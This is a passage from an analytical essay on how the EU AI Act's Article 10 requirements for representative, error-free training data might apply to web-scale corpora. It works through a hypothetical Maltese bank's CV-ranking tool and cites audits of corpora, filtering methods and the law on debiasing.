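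Article 8 of the Act offers a better standard. It requires providers to meet the high-risk requirements taking into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art", wording that both the Council and Parliament had asked for in the 2023 negotiations. By this standard, data are clean enough if generally accepted methods could not make them substantially cleaner. The standard would rise as tools improve. In 2021, few people would have expected a provider to use a model to assess every document in a web-scale corpus for factual accuracy, but JoyAI's developers now do this routinely.

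The Act makes some allowance for a small company's limited means. Article 17 lets providers adapt their quality management systems, which include data management, to the size of their organisation, but they must still maintain the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance. A start-up may therefore keep simpler records than a large bank, but its data should not contain more errors merely because it has less money.

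Other EU laws explain such phrases more carefully. The 2019 copyright directive requires large content-sharing platforms to make "best efforts" to obtain permission from rightholders, and it lists what to consider, including the size of the service and the cost of suitable tools. The AI Act has no such list for Article 10. Under the medical devices regulation, reducing risks "as far as possible" means reducing them without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A similar limit would make sense for data, so that a duty to reduce errors would not require a provider to make its data less representative. For example, a filter that removes misspelt text may also remove much of what people write in regional dialects.

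The most plausible reading is that data must be as free of errors and as complete as a competent provider could make them with established methods, at a cost proportionate to the risk and without harming the data's other qualities. A provider's own means would matter mainly when it cannot access the data at all, as with the bank's licensed model. Even then, a court might find that the provider could have chosen a supplier whose model had better-documented data.

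To prove a breach, an authority would have to show that the training data had errors or gaps that the provider could have avoided. The provider's own records would be the most damaging evidence, for example if engineers had reported that thousands of hiring decisions were labelled wrongly and a manager had decided to train on them anyway. An authority could also run a widely used cleaning tool on a random sample of the data and count the faults it finds. Openly documented pipelines such as Olmo 3's would help to show what normal practice is. A biased ranking is much weaker evidence, because a system can treat people unfairly even if every record in its training data is correct.

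Article 74 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give authorities access to the data sets used to develop it. The bank can hand over its test data and any fine-tuning data, but not a corpus it has never had. Authorities would probably find it easiest to prove a breach against companies that assembled their own data or kept honest records of their data's flaws.

On its Article 10 page, the European Commission summarises the requirement as data that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The summary leaves out both qualifiers and the requirement of completeness, so on errors it is closer to the 2021 proposal than to the law. It is not legally binding, and the correct text appears just below it. But a small company that reads only the summary will think it must remove every error and may not realise that gaps in its data matter.

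### What the Omnibus left unresolved

The Digital Omnibus of 2026 gave legislators a chance to clarify the wording, but they left paragraph 3 unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a similar criticism of the Omnibus as a whole. She thinks that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that its main problems lie in its design, which later deadlines cannot fix. Her examples include unfinished technical standards that must cover sectors as different as healthcare and law enforcement, and a shortage of bodies qualified to assess products. She argues that a company that could not comply because a standard did not exist may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives.

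Raposo does not discuss data quality, and her argument only partly applies to it. The most excessive demand in Article 10, for data with no errors at all, had been removed by 2024. The remaining problem is mainly uncertainty, and she has a point there, because the Omnibus did not make the meaning of "possible" any clearer to providers. The extra time could still help if the standards bodies use it to specify which checks are enough. In its position paper *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), written on behalf of European AI start-ups and smaller companies, EAIF had complained that the standards were unlikely to be ready in time. But a technical standard cannot settle whether the bank is legally responsible for the developer's corpus.

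Digital rights groups object to the delay itself. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) rejected calls to "stop the clock" before the Commission made its proposal. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* warns that if legislators reopen laws before they apply, powerful companies will treat implementation as a second chance to weaken them.

Raposo's image of a frozen clock leaves out the delay's lasting effect on the data quality duty. The Act exempts most systems already on the market when the duty takes effect, so a company that starts selling a CV-ranking tool in the sixteen months between the old deadline and the new one may never have to show that its training data were good enough.

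## What "sufficiently representative" can mean for a web-scale corpus

Suppose the bank with the CV-ranking tool is in Malta, and half of its applicants write in Maltese. The model it licenses learned from about 6 trillion tokens, very few of them Maltese. Whether the corpus is "sufficiently representative" depends on what it should represent. The AI Act does not define the term, which has at least four meanings:

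- mirroring a population, so that each group's share of the data equals its share of, for example, EU residents;
- covering every relevant group, with enough data on each one whatever its size;
- matching the conditions of use, so that the data resemble the applications a Maltese bank receives;
- matching the web, so that the corpus is a fair sample of what people publish online.

In survey statistics, mirroring goes back at least to the 1890s, when the statistician Anders Kiær proposed surveying an "approximate miniature" of a population instead of counting everyone. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that no miniature can match a population on every characteristic at once. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics already give more than a million combinations, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. Data that accurately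 mirrors a population can also be unjust. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the normal premium for two-thirds of the normal benefit, citing mortality data that reflected slavery and discrimination. A corpus that faithfully mirrored past hiring decisions could be unjust in the same way.

Researchers who build data sets more often use "representative" to mean coverage than to mean a miniature. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reviewed 108 papers that introduced data sets at a leading AI conference in 2021. They found coverage in 61 percent of the papers and a miniature in 14 percent. In another 9 percent, the researchers only asserted that their data were representative. Common Crawl instead aims for a data set that is "representative of the open web", according to Skrenta (2026) in *Q2 2026 Update*.

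Coverage and conditions of use fit Article 10 best, because the article refers to the groups the system will affect and the setting in which it will operate. "Sufficiently" suggests a threshold rather than an exact proportion. The article does not use the web as a standard, so a developer whose corpus accurately represents the web could still be in breach.

The provider must also know which population its data should represent. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which covers AI in products that need safety certification, notes that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The bank can count its applicants, but a model developer does not know who will use its model, or on whom.

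### Why mirroring and coverage conflict

If a group makes up 0.1 percent of applicants, a sample of 10,000 applications that mirrors the applicants contains about ten from that group. The random error in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. The provider therefore needs similar numbers from each group to learn about all of them equally reliably, but then the sample no longer mirrors the applicants.

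Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured this conflict with US census data on 195,665 workers in California. They fitted simple models to samples of 31,306 people to predict income from characteristics such as age, education and race. For the mirroring sample, they drew people from 54 groups defined by age, sex and race, in proportion to each group's size. For one coverage sample, they made people with unusual combinations of characteristics more likely to be selected.

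The coverage sample increased the average squared error from 0.7915 to 0.8321, or about 5 percent, but it reduced the gap between the predictions for White and Native American workers from 0.2401 to 0.1637. A gap of 0.24 means that at some income level, the shares of the two groups with predictions below that level differed by 24 percentage points. A different method of achieving coverage raised the error only to 0.7989, but it reduced the gap only to 0.2144.

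The gap could shrink without predictions for Native Americans becoming more accurate, since actual incomes differ too. A measure that accounts for actual incomes also improved, but it was tiny to begin with. The experiment is still good evidence that a provider cannot maximise both kinds of representativeness, although the conflict can be mild. Providers can be criticised either way because, as Chasalow and Levy note, people use "representation bias" both for samples with the wrong proportions and for correctly proportioned samples that serve small groups badly.

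### How much Maltese is enough

One can calculate how far a corpus is from any chosen target. Let p(g) be the share of group g in the target and q(g) its share in the corpus. The reweighting ratio is

w(g) = p(g) / q(g)

If a developer gives every text from group g this weight in training, the weighted corpus has the target's proportions, because q(g) × w(g) = p(g). A ratio of 3 means each of the group's texts should count three times.

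*MrBERT* (2026), a report on multilingual models that analyse text rather than generate it, gives exact token counts by language. Maltese accounts for 1.63 billion of the 6.11 trillion tokens, or 0.027 percent, and English for 67 percent. Malta has about 570,000 of the EU's 450 million inhabitants, or about 0.13 percent. The table shows what each meaning of "representative" would require.

| Target | Target share of Maltese | Reweighting ratio |
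|---|---|---|
| Mirror the EU's population | 0.13% | About 5 |
| Equal coverage of the 24 official EU languages | 4.2% | About 156 |
| Match the Maltese bank's applications | 50% | About 1,880 |
| Match the web | Perhaps 0.003% | About 0.1 |

The web figure is a rough estimate for HPLT 3.0, a very large public collection of web text, but it suggests that MrBERT's corpus already has too much Maltese by that standard, though almost none by the bank's. Requiring equal amounts of each language is also an extreme form of coverage, because a model may not need as much Maltese as German to be useful. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model intended to support all 24 official EU languages, a goal that does not require equal shares.

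If the corpus stays the same size and the developer finds no new Maltese text, the ratio is also the number of times the model trains on each Maltese document. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that a few passes over the same text can be nearly as useful as fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes falls sharply. Eventually the model overfits, meaning it learns the repeated documents so closely that it gets worse at new ones.

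Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small amount of valuable text with plentiful general text. In one series, they mixed 50 million German tokens with English. The model barely learned from the German when its share of the mixture was too small, and overfitted when the share was so large that the same examples were repeated too often. The general text delayed overfitting, so a developer can repeat text in a small language more times within a large mixture than when training on that text alone.

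*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that larger models overfit more easily, and that strong weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, reduced overfitting by about 70 percent in its experiments. A ratio of 5 therefore seems achievable, but 156 probably is not, at least by repetition alone. Training on every Maltese document 1,880 times would be pointless. If a corpus contains no Maltese, as is the case for JoyAI's web documents, q is zero and changing the weight cannot help.

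Developers reweight their data cautiously. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from Spain whose developers deliberately repeated text in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. After sampling, Maltese accounted for 0.091 percent of the words, still below Malta's share of the EU population.

Machine translation can supply much more text. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of good English web text into 36 languages, producing 182 times as much Maltese text as HPLT 3.0 contains. They also trained small models on translated text in five other languages, including Danish and Italian. On standard tests, these models needed 72 percent fewer tokens to match models trained on original text in those languages. Part of the advantage may come from the better English source material, and many such tests are themselves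 translations from English.

In Norwegian, original text still gave better results than translated text on idioms and local knowledge. Translated pages describe the places, people and customs that English-speaking writers chose to write about. They could help the bank's tool read Maltese sentences, but probably not judge whether a Maltese vocational certificate is suitable for a job. A developer that counts translations as Maltese text can meet a numerical target without adding anything written by Maltese people.

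### What audits of web corpora have found

Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) built HPLT 3.0, a corpus of some 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, and compared it with three others. English makes up 78 percent of the tokens in FineWeb, 55 percent in HPLT 3.0, 38 percent in MADLAD-400 and 35 percent in HPLT 2.0. All four corpora come from web crawls, so the developers' choices of crawls and filters greatly affect the mix of languages.

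Even the web's composition is in dispute. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) puts English at only 22 percent of pages on the million most visited websites, and attributes higher estimates to methods that neglect multilingual sites. This figure counts pages rather than tokens, so it does not contradict the others. But "matching the web" is a poor legal standard, because the target depends on what one counts.

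The amount of text in a language also does not follow its number of speakers. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open model from Switzerland, lists the languages in FineWeb2, a non-English companion corpus to FineWeb. The corpus has 62.7 million documents in Czech, which has roughly 10 million speakers, but only 57.8 million in Standard Arabic, the written language of several hundred million people.

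Token counts can also make a language seem much better represented than it is. Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers read random samples in 23 languages, on average 348 documents each. In most languages, few documents were in the wrong language, but between 66 and 75 percent of the Bosnian documents were not Bosnian, and most of the Bosnian collection was Serbian. In up to 25 of the language collections, mainly for smaller languages and especially African ones, more than half of the documents came from biblical websites.

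It is harder to establish where pages come from. Common Crawl treats the ending of a web address, such as .de or .com, as a significant indicator of whether its data favour certain countries. According to its statistics, 42 percent of pages in a 2025 crawl had country endings and 55 percent had generic ones. Generic endings do not identify a country, so this method cannot show where more than half of the pages come from. Common Crawl is trying to broaden its coverage, where a single crawl holds about 2.7 billion pages. Its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports that 67 people had contributed over 4,700 non-English addresses as starting points.

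Audits by social group are harder still, because people who write web pages seldom state their ethnicity, age or disability. A page's language is a poor substitute for this information, since many Maltese people, for example, also write in English. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a corpus that Google had made from Common Crawl, partly by removing pages that contained words from a blocklist. They used a statistical model to guess each document's dialect, and estimated that the blocklist removed 42 percent of documents in African American English, 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English and about 6 percent in White American English. The model may have mislabeled some documents, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

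Newer filters also change the mix, in less obvious ways. *Apertus* kept the best 10 or 33 percent of documents in 20 widely used languages but sampled documents at random in all the others. Its German training text was therefore selected for quality, but its Maltese text was not. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which describes a corpus covering more than 2,000 languages, warns that fixed thresholds do not work consistently across languages. For example, a minimum word count is stricter for languages that express more meaning in each word.

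Deduplication can shift the proportions too. Oepen and colleagues removed near-copies across all crawls for most languages in HPLT 3.0, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, to save computation. Copies of an English page from different crawls could therefore survive, which probably inflates English's share. Removing near-copies across all crawls made the smaller collections more varied. In HPLT 2.0, more than 20 languages got at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia, compared with only seven in HPLT 3.0.

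### Whether good fine-tuning data can make up for a skewed corpus

Given these audits, no web corpus is likely to be representative enough for ranking job applicants in Malta. But Article 10(3) allows data sets to meet the quality criteria in combination. The bank could fine-tune the model on applications that cover all the relevant groups, and reasonably argue that the corpus and the applications together are sufficiently representative.

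This argument is quite plausible if representativeness is judged by coverage or conditions of use, because the combination would contain what the corpus lacks. Even a million applications would leave the corpus's proportions almost unchanged, since they would add only about one token for every 6,000 in the pretraining corpus. But fine-tuning comes last and concerns the actual task, so each of its tokens has far more influence on the rankings. The clause must have some limit, because read literally it would even let excellent testing data make up for poor training data, although a model learns nothing from its tests.

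In practice, the argument depends on whether bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning. In 2022, Ryan Steed and colleagues tested this on two tasks, including identifying people's occupations from short biographies. Reducing the stereotypes in a language model before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the discrimination better, which supports the bank's position. But simply changing how often certain words occurred together in the fine-tuning data had little effect on a pretrained model, so balancing the applications might not be enough.

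Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky reported a more encouraging result for image models in 2023. The models inherited biases from pretraining, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with little loss of accuracy.

The most worrying evidence concerns a hidden bias against a dialect. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked language models to guess people's jobs from texts written in African American English or standard American English. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to the writers of African American English. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable, but it had not removed the prejudice against the dialect. The study examined general post-training rather than fine-tuning on a representative set of applications, so it does not refute the bank's argument, but it does show that a correction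 can remove the bias developers look for and leave another in place.

*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) states that removing bias from a finished model is far more complex than choosing representative data at the start, but does not test this claim. It may be true for a small, purpose-built data set, but nobody can easily choose 6 trillion representative tokens. For a general-purpose model, correcting the finished model is probably more practical, provided that somebody tests the result on the groups concerned.

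A missing language is a different problem from a prejudice. Fine-tuning can change how a model uses what it has learned, but a model trained on very little Maltese has learned less of the language. If the bank has 10,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each, they total 10 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the Maltese already in MrBERT's corpus.

Some evidence suggests that earlier exposure matters. *MELABenchv1* (2025) compared models on Maltese tasks and found that those trained to follow instructions tended to do better if their training data included more languages. Most of this advantage disappeared when the comparison excluded models trained on over 100 languages. Those models had all been trained on some Maltese, so training on many other languages seems to be a weak substitute for training on Maltese itself.

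The combination clause therefore gives a provider a reasonable defence against a claim that the proportions in its data are skewed, but a weak one if the pretraining corpus contains almost none of a group's language. It does not help a bank that uses the model unchanged, unless the developer's own post-training data happen to suit the bank's purpose.

### Using sensitive data to check for bias

To check whether its applications cover ethnic minorities and disabled people, the bank needs to know which applicants belong to these groups. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, but the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids companies to process special categories such as ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the old Article 10(5), the AI Act's original answer to this conflict between data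 protection and non-discrimination law. Its replacement, Article 4a, permits the bank to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The *Article 4a* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the conditions, which apply on top of the GDPR:

- (a) other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- (b) the provider limits reuse technically and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation;
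- (c) it strictly controls and documents access;
- (d) no other party receives the data or has access to them;
- (e) it deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- (f) its records explain why it had to use sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The bank could ask applicants about their ethnic origin, compare how the tool ranks each group and adjust the fine-tuning data. But under condition (d), it apparently could not send the labelled applications to the model's developer, who may be better able to correct the problem. Once it had deleted the data, it would also need new data to repeat the check when the developer updates the model. The permission covers detecting and correcting bias, not demonstrating representativeness in general. Counting groups is often the first step in finding bias, but the bank could not rely on the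 permission if it only wanted figures for its technical documentation.

Model developers have the same permission, but it may not help them much with pretraining data, because they would usually have to infer a writer's ethnicity from a name or dialect. The Court of Justice has held that the special protection also covers data that reveal sensitive characteristics indirectly. Labelling billions of pages this way would create a collection of sensitive and often wrong guesses, which would be hard to defend as strictly necessary. Testing the finished model with invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name would reveal some biases without inferring any writer's ethnicity.

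Even an organisation that has data on ethnicity may be unable to build a non-discriminatory system, according to IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*.

Providers can expect little help from technical standards in judging what is strictly necessary. Davenport (2025), who led the working group on data and bias, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* why the European committee drafting the AI standards was not standardising the old Article 10(5). The provision was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and the committee lacked both earlier work to draw on and specific expertise. He singled out "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled" as hard to standardise, and asked for help. Legislators kept both phrases in Article 4a, so for now a bank that wants to ask its applicants about their ethnic origin must decide for itself whether synthetic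 data would be good enough.

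## What "free of errors" can mean for unlabelled text

If the bank fine-tunes its model on old job applications, each application has a label such as "hired" or "rejected". A label that contradicts the personnel records is an error, and the bank can correct it. Pretraining text has no such labels, and the AI Act does not define "error". Whether a web corpus is free of errors "to the best extent possible" therefore depends on what one decides to count as an error.

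### Why a false sentence can be correct data

In pretraining, the label for each stretch of text is simply the next token. If the text is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", training makes the model more likely to continue the first five words with "Sydney". The quantity that training minimises is

loss = −log p(next token | preceding text)

This formula does not depend on what the capital of Australia is. If 3 in 100 texts that begin this way continue with "Sydney", a model that predicts them perfectly will give "Sydney" a probability of 3 percent. The false sentence is correct data in the sense that it accurately records what somebody wrote.

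Research on data quality does not settle what "free of errors" means for unlabelled text. In a standard framework that Wang and colleagues describe, data are accurate if they match the true values of whatever they represent. Text taken from a web page might therefore have to match the words on the original page or the facts in the world. Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, observe that engineers mostly worry about wrong labels, inconsistencies and shifts in the data, while the Act sets targets and leaves open how to reach them.

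At least four different things could be called errors:

- recording errors, where the data differ from their source, for example because software lost half of a table;
- false statements, where the source itself is wrong;
- wrong annotations, where a person or program attached an incorrect label, such as a wrong language tag or a wrong answer to a test question;
- unlawful content, which the developer may not use, or may use only under certain conditions.

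Unlawful content fits the word "error" worst, because it can be true. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) explains that a public social media post can still be personal data, that EU copyright can protect an extract of eleven words, and that a platform's terms may forbid automated collection. None of this depends on whether the post is accurate, although the GDPR does have a separate accuracy principle for personal data. Recording errors and wrong annotations fit the word easily. False statements are difficult to classify, as some examples show.

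A novel in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo contains no error, because nobody is claiming that he did. But if extraction software drops the title and keeps only one chapter, the text may look like inaccurate history. A newspaper article that quotes a politician's lie to refute it is also accurate, though a program searching for the false claim might flag it. A 1995 textbook that counts Pluto among the planets was correct when it was published and is still good evidence of what people taught then, but it is a poor source for answering astronomy questions today.

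Text garbled during extraction is clearly an error, because the copy no longer matches a sound source. Machine-generated text needs no special rule, because an invented court case is false whether a person or a model wrote it. However, a developer that generates its own training text can choose the model, the instructions and the checks, so it can prevent more errors than it could in pages written by strangers. "To the best extent possible" should therefore mean a stricter standard for that developer.

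Whether an error matters also depends on the intended purpose. *SMOL* (2025) describes translations into 115 under-represented languages. A language model wrote some of the source documents, and three people checked the facts in each of 584 documents. The team then flagged the documents with errors instead of deleting them, since a translator has to render a false sentence as faithfully as a true one. For the bank's CV-ranking tool, a wrong date for a medieval battle is equally harmless, but not a false statement about what a Maltese vocational certificate qualifies its holder to do.

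The most sensible reading is probably that recording errors and wrong annotations count whenever they could affect the system's purpose, and that false statements count only if they meet the same condition and the text presents them as fact. This still leaves room for judgement. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) sorts fact-checkers' verdicts into "true" and "false", and puts "unproven" claims and mixtures of truth and falsehood under "false". Sorting them differently would give a different error rate for the same text.

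### Estimating an error rate is cheap

Once a developer has defined an error, it can estimate how common errors are by checking a random sample. To estimate a share p to within a margin d at 95 percent confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

documents. For a rate near 10 percent and a margin of one percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0001, or about 3,460. The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula, so the same sample works for ten million documents or ten billion. As an illustration, if each document took half an hour to check, the work would take one person about a year. Chinese rules on training data already rely on sampling.

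The checker does not even have to be very accurate, provided that one knows how often it is wrong. Suppose it catches a share s of flawed documents and wrongly flags a share f of good ones. If it flags a share r of the sample, the true rate is

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

For example, if a checker with s = 95 percent and f = 1 percent flags 2.88 percent of the sample, the estimated true rate is 2 percent. The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, and the developer still needs people to establish s and f.

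It matters more whether one counts errors by statement or by document. Suppose 3.3 percent of statements are wrong and each document contains 50 of them. If errors were spread at random, 81 percent of documents would contain at least one (1 − 0.967⁵⁰). Real errors cluster in bad documents, so the true figure would be lower. But a rule against documents with any false statement would probably still exclude most long texts, including most good encyclopaedia articles.

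### Removing errors is hard

Removing all errors requires a correct decision about every document, which high average accuracy does not guarantee. Suppose 2 percent of a corpus of 10 billion documents, or 200 million, are flawed. A filter that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly rejects only 1 percent of good documents would be excellent by current standards. It would still leave 10 million flawed documents and discard 98 million good ones, about a third of everything it rejected.

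The filter would have reduced the flawed share from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent, but the result would still not be "free of errors". A second pass with the same filter would change nothing, because the filter had already accepted every remaining document. A stricter threshold would catch more of the flawed documents but also remove more good text, and those losses might fall unevenly, as they did with C4's blocklist.

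Checking facts is harder than this illustration assumes. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested two automatic checkers on human-labelled claims from biographies. The checkers had a reference text to compare each claim with, and were right 83 and 84 percent of the time. If a filter caught 83 percent of flawed documents and wrongly rejected 17 percent of good ones, it would leave 34 million flawed documents in the same corpus and discard about 1.7 billion good ones. Developers would not use such a filter, and authorities should not want them to.

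An authority could more reasonably ask a developer to measure the error rate, apply established filters and then measure it again. It could check the developer's figures by drawing its own sample.

### How often software garbles web pages

Recording errors are the easiest to measure, because one can compare the extracted text with the original page. Foley (2026) did this in *WCXB* for 2,008 pages of seven types. The F1 score combines the share of a page's real content that a tool kept with the share of the tool's output that was real content, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives results for Trafilatura and Resiliparse, which were used to build the well-known corpora FineWeb and DCLM respectively, and for a tool that Foley developed.

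| Page type | Trafilatura | Resiliparse | Foley's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Documentation | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Forum | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Product page | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Extraction tools do badly on forums partly because some mistake users' posts for the comments under an article and delete them. Resiliparse kept 75 percent of the short passages that a correct extraction had to contain, but also 23 percent of the menu text and similar clutter. Trafilatura kept 70 percent of the passages and 7 percent of the clutter. The scores may be slightly too high because they count matching words regardless of order, so a scrambled table could score well.

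Foley tuned the new tool on these pages, but the tool also scored higher than Trafilatura on 511 pages kept aside for testing, with 0.90 against 0.84. It was also faster, taking 44 milliseconds a page instead of 97. *AICC* reports a similar advantage for its own model-based parser on another benchmark, with 0.82 against 0.64 and 0.62 for the same two established tools. Both comparisons come from people with a tool to promote, but they suggest that a developer could avoid many recording errors with an acceptable amount of computing, which is what the Act's qualifier is about.

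The choice of extraction tool also affects which pages pass the filters. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, extracted the same pages with three tools and applied identical filters to the results. Of the pages that passed with at least one tool, only 39 percent passed with more than one. The tools also damaged tables in different ways. One usually deleted them, another sometimes merged columns, and the third could lose the contents of cells. In a table of qualifications and the jobs they give access to, a merged column can turn a true statement into a false one. Developers that keep the original HTML can repair such errors by extracting the text again.

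### How much of the text is false

No comparable estimate seems to exist for false statements in a whole web corpus. The best figure is for Wikipedia, which most developers treat as one of their better sources. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 random facts from the English edition and had an AI system search the rest of the encyclopaedia for contradictions. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the sample. With 99 percent confidence, the true rate is between 1.6 and 5.0 percent, which would mean at least 37 million contradicted facts.

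This figure may overstate or understate the error rate. A contradiction shows that one of two statements is wrong but not which, so some of the 23 facts may be true. The method also misses any false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts, and the system may have overlooked some contradictions. In a larger collection of confirmed contradictions, more than half involved conflicting numbers, and many of those numbers differed by exactly one, typically in a year. Few of these errors would matter for ranking job applicants.

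The open web is probably worse, at least on some subjects. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched three public corpora for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. They estimated that 46,000 documents in Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, supported a link between vaccines and autism. These made up 31 percent of the documents that took a side. For the claim that magnets relieve arthritis, the share was 66 percent, though that was only about 330 documents. False claims can therefore outnumber corrections on subjects that experts seldom write about. The figures do not show how much medical text is false overall, because the researchers chose the claims for being dubious and used GPT-4o to judge which side each document took.

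Automatic detection is improving but still unreliable. When Semnani and colleagues gave their system a contradicted fact and a consistent one, it rated the contradicted fact as more suspicious about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) studied printed newspaper corrections and built test cases from them. The errors included wrong units and wrongly converted Japanese characters, which tests for AI-invented facts tend to leave out. GPT-5.4 achieved an F1 score of only 52 percent at identifying which words were wrong. Newer models may do better, but running a large model over billions of documents and searching to verify each claim would be very expensive.

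### What quality filters select

Most of the quality filters that developers use were not built to detect errors, though a provider accused of using faulty data would no doubt point to them. Two designs are common. In one, a large language model rates a sample of pages, for example on their educational value from 0 to 5, and developers train a small classifier to predict the ratings. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used selection from FineWeb, was made this way. In the other, developers train a classifier to distinguish a set of trusted texts from ordinary web pages. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), the filter for Google's PaLM model used Wikipedia, books and pages from OpenWebText as good examples and Common Crawl as bad ones.

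An ideal classifier of the second type gives document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the trusted set and on the web. A type of text that is rare in the trusted set can thus score highly if it is even rarer on the web. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 percent, the score is 0.91, while text that is equally common in both scores only 0.5.

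In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text that such classifiers had selected. Stricter selection generally made the models better at school science questions but often made them worse at predicting the trusted texts. The researchers conclude that the scores measure something close to similarity of style or subject, and that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text.

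The ratings-based filters also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web documents in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information the same. Average scores rose on all three filters they tested, and 5 to 7 percent of the documents, depending on the filter, passed a threshold they had failed before. The model may have accidentally changed some content, but that is unlikely to explain such a consistent effect. These filters are therefore more likely to admit a false claim in encyclopaedic prose than a true one in a clumsy forum post.

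Much of the remaining effect comes from the choice of subject. *Organize the Web* (2025) copied the FineWeb-Edu filter's mix of topics and formats but picked documents at random within each category. This recovered 84 percent of the filter's average benefit on standard tests. The same procedure recovered only 35 percent for the DCLM filter, so that filter depends more on choosing particular documents. The paper notes that topic and format do not capture factual errors.

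Some newer filters do rate accuracy. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) includes it among several dimensions, as does the JoyAI team's scoring. For *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models, developers labelled documents as low, medium or high quality partly by their factual reliability and use of credible sources. Their classifier correctly identified 1,930 of 2,493 high-quality documents, or 77 percent, and put only 32 in the lowest class. It needed only about 2,800 hours of processor time for 6.5 billion documents. But a classifier that doesn't check a page against other sources can assess only whether the page seems reliable, and a skilled writer can make false claims seem reliable.

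People also sometimes disagree about quality. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators rated each of 511 documents for educational value, and at least two gave the same score for 78.5 percent of the documents. The best small classifiers ranked documents in roughly the same order as the annotators, with a correlation of about 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people classified 1,150 documents by features such as subject and educational level, and each person agreed more with two language models than with the other people.

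Such agreement may only mean that automatic raters apply the instructions consistently, not that their scores can be trusted. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked 100 documents whose scores had changed most with the rewriting, and human raters scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the language model had. There is little evidence on accuracy. *CHASE* (2026), a study of search results, reports a correlation of 0.58 between human and model ratings that combined factual accuracy, completeness and usefulness, but it used only 60 documents. The fact-checkers for SMOL, who had to cite sources for their verdicts, agreed closely with one another. Asking raters for evidence probably helps more than defining the score better.

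A developer's quality scores are therefore weak evidence that its corpus is free of false statements, though they are better evidence that the developer has removed spam, garbled text and pages with little content.

### Annotations and test sets

In post-training, where people or models write answers and compare them, "error" has its ordinary meaning again. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) used a language model to check 40 randomly chosen training answers against outside sources and found clear factual errors in 11. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 16 to 43 percent, and no person verified the model's verdicts. The result is also weak evidence about the data of large developers, who rarely publish theirs. But a data set of this kind is small enough to check in full, so its provider has little excuse for leaving such errors in.

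Errors are harder to identify in comparisons between answers. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the people who ranked answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Some of the disagreements must have been mistakes, but many were presumably differences of taste, in which neither label is an error, as when two careful people prefer different cover letters.

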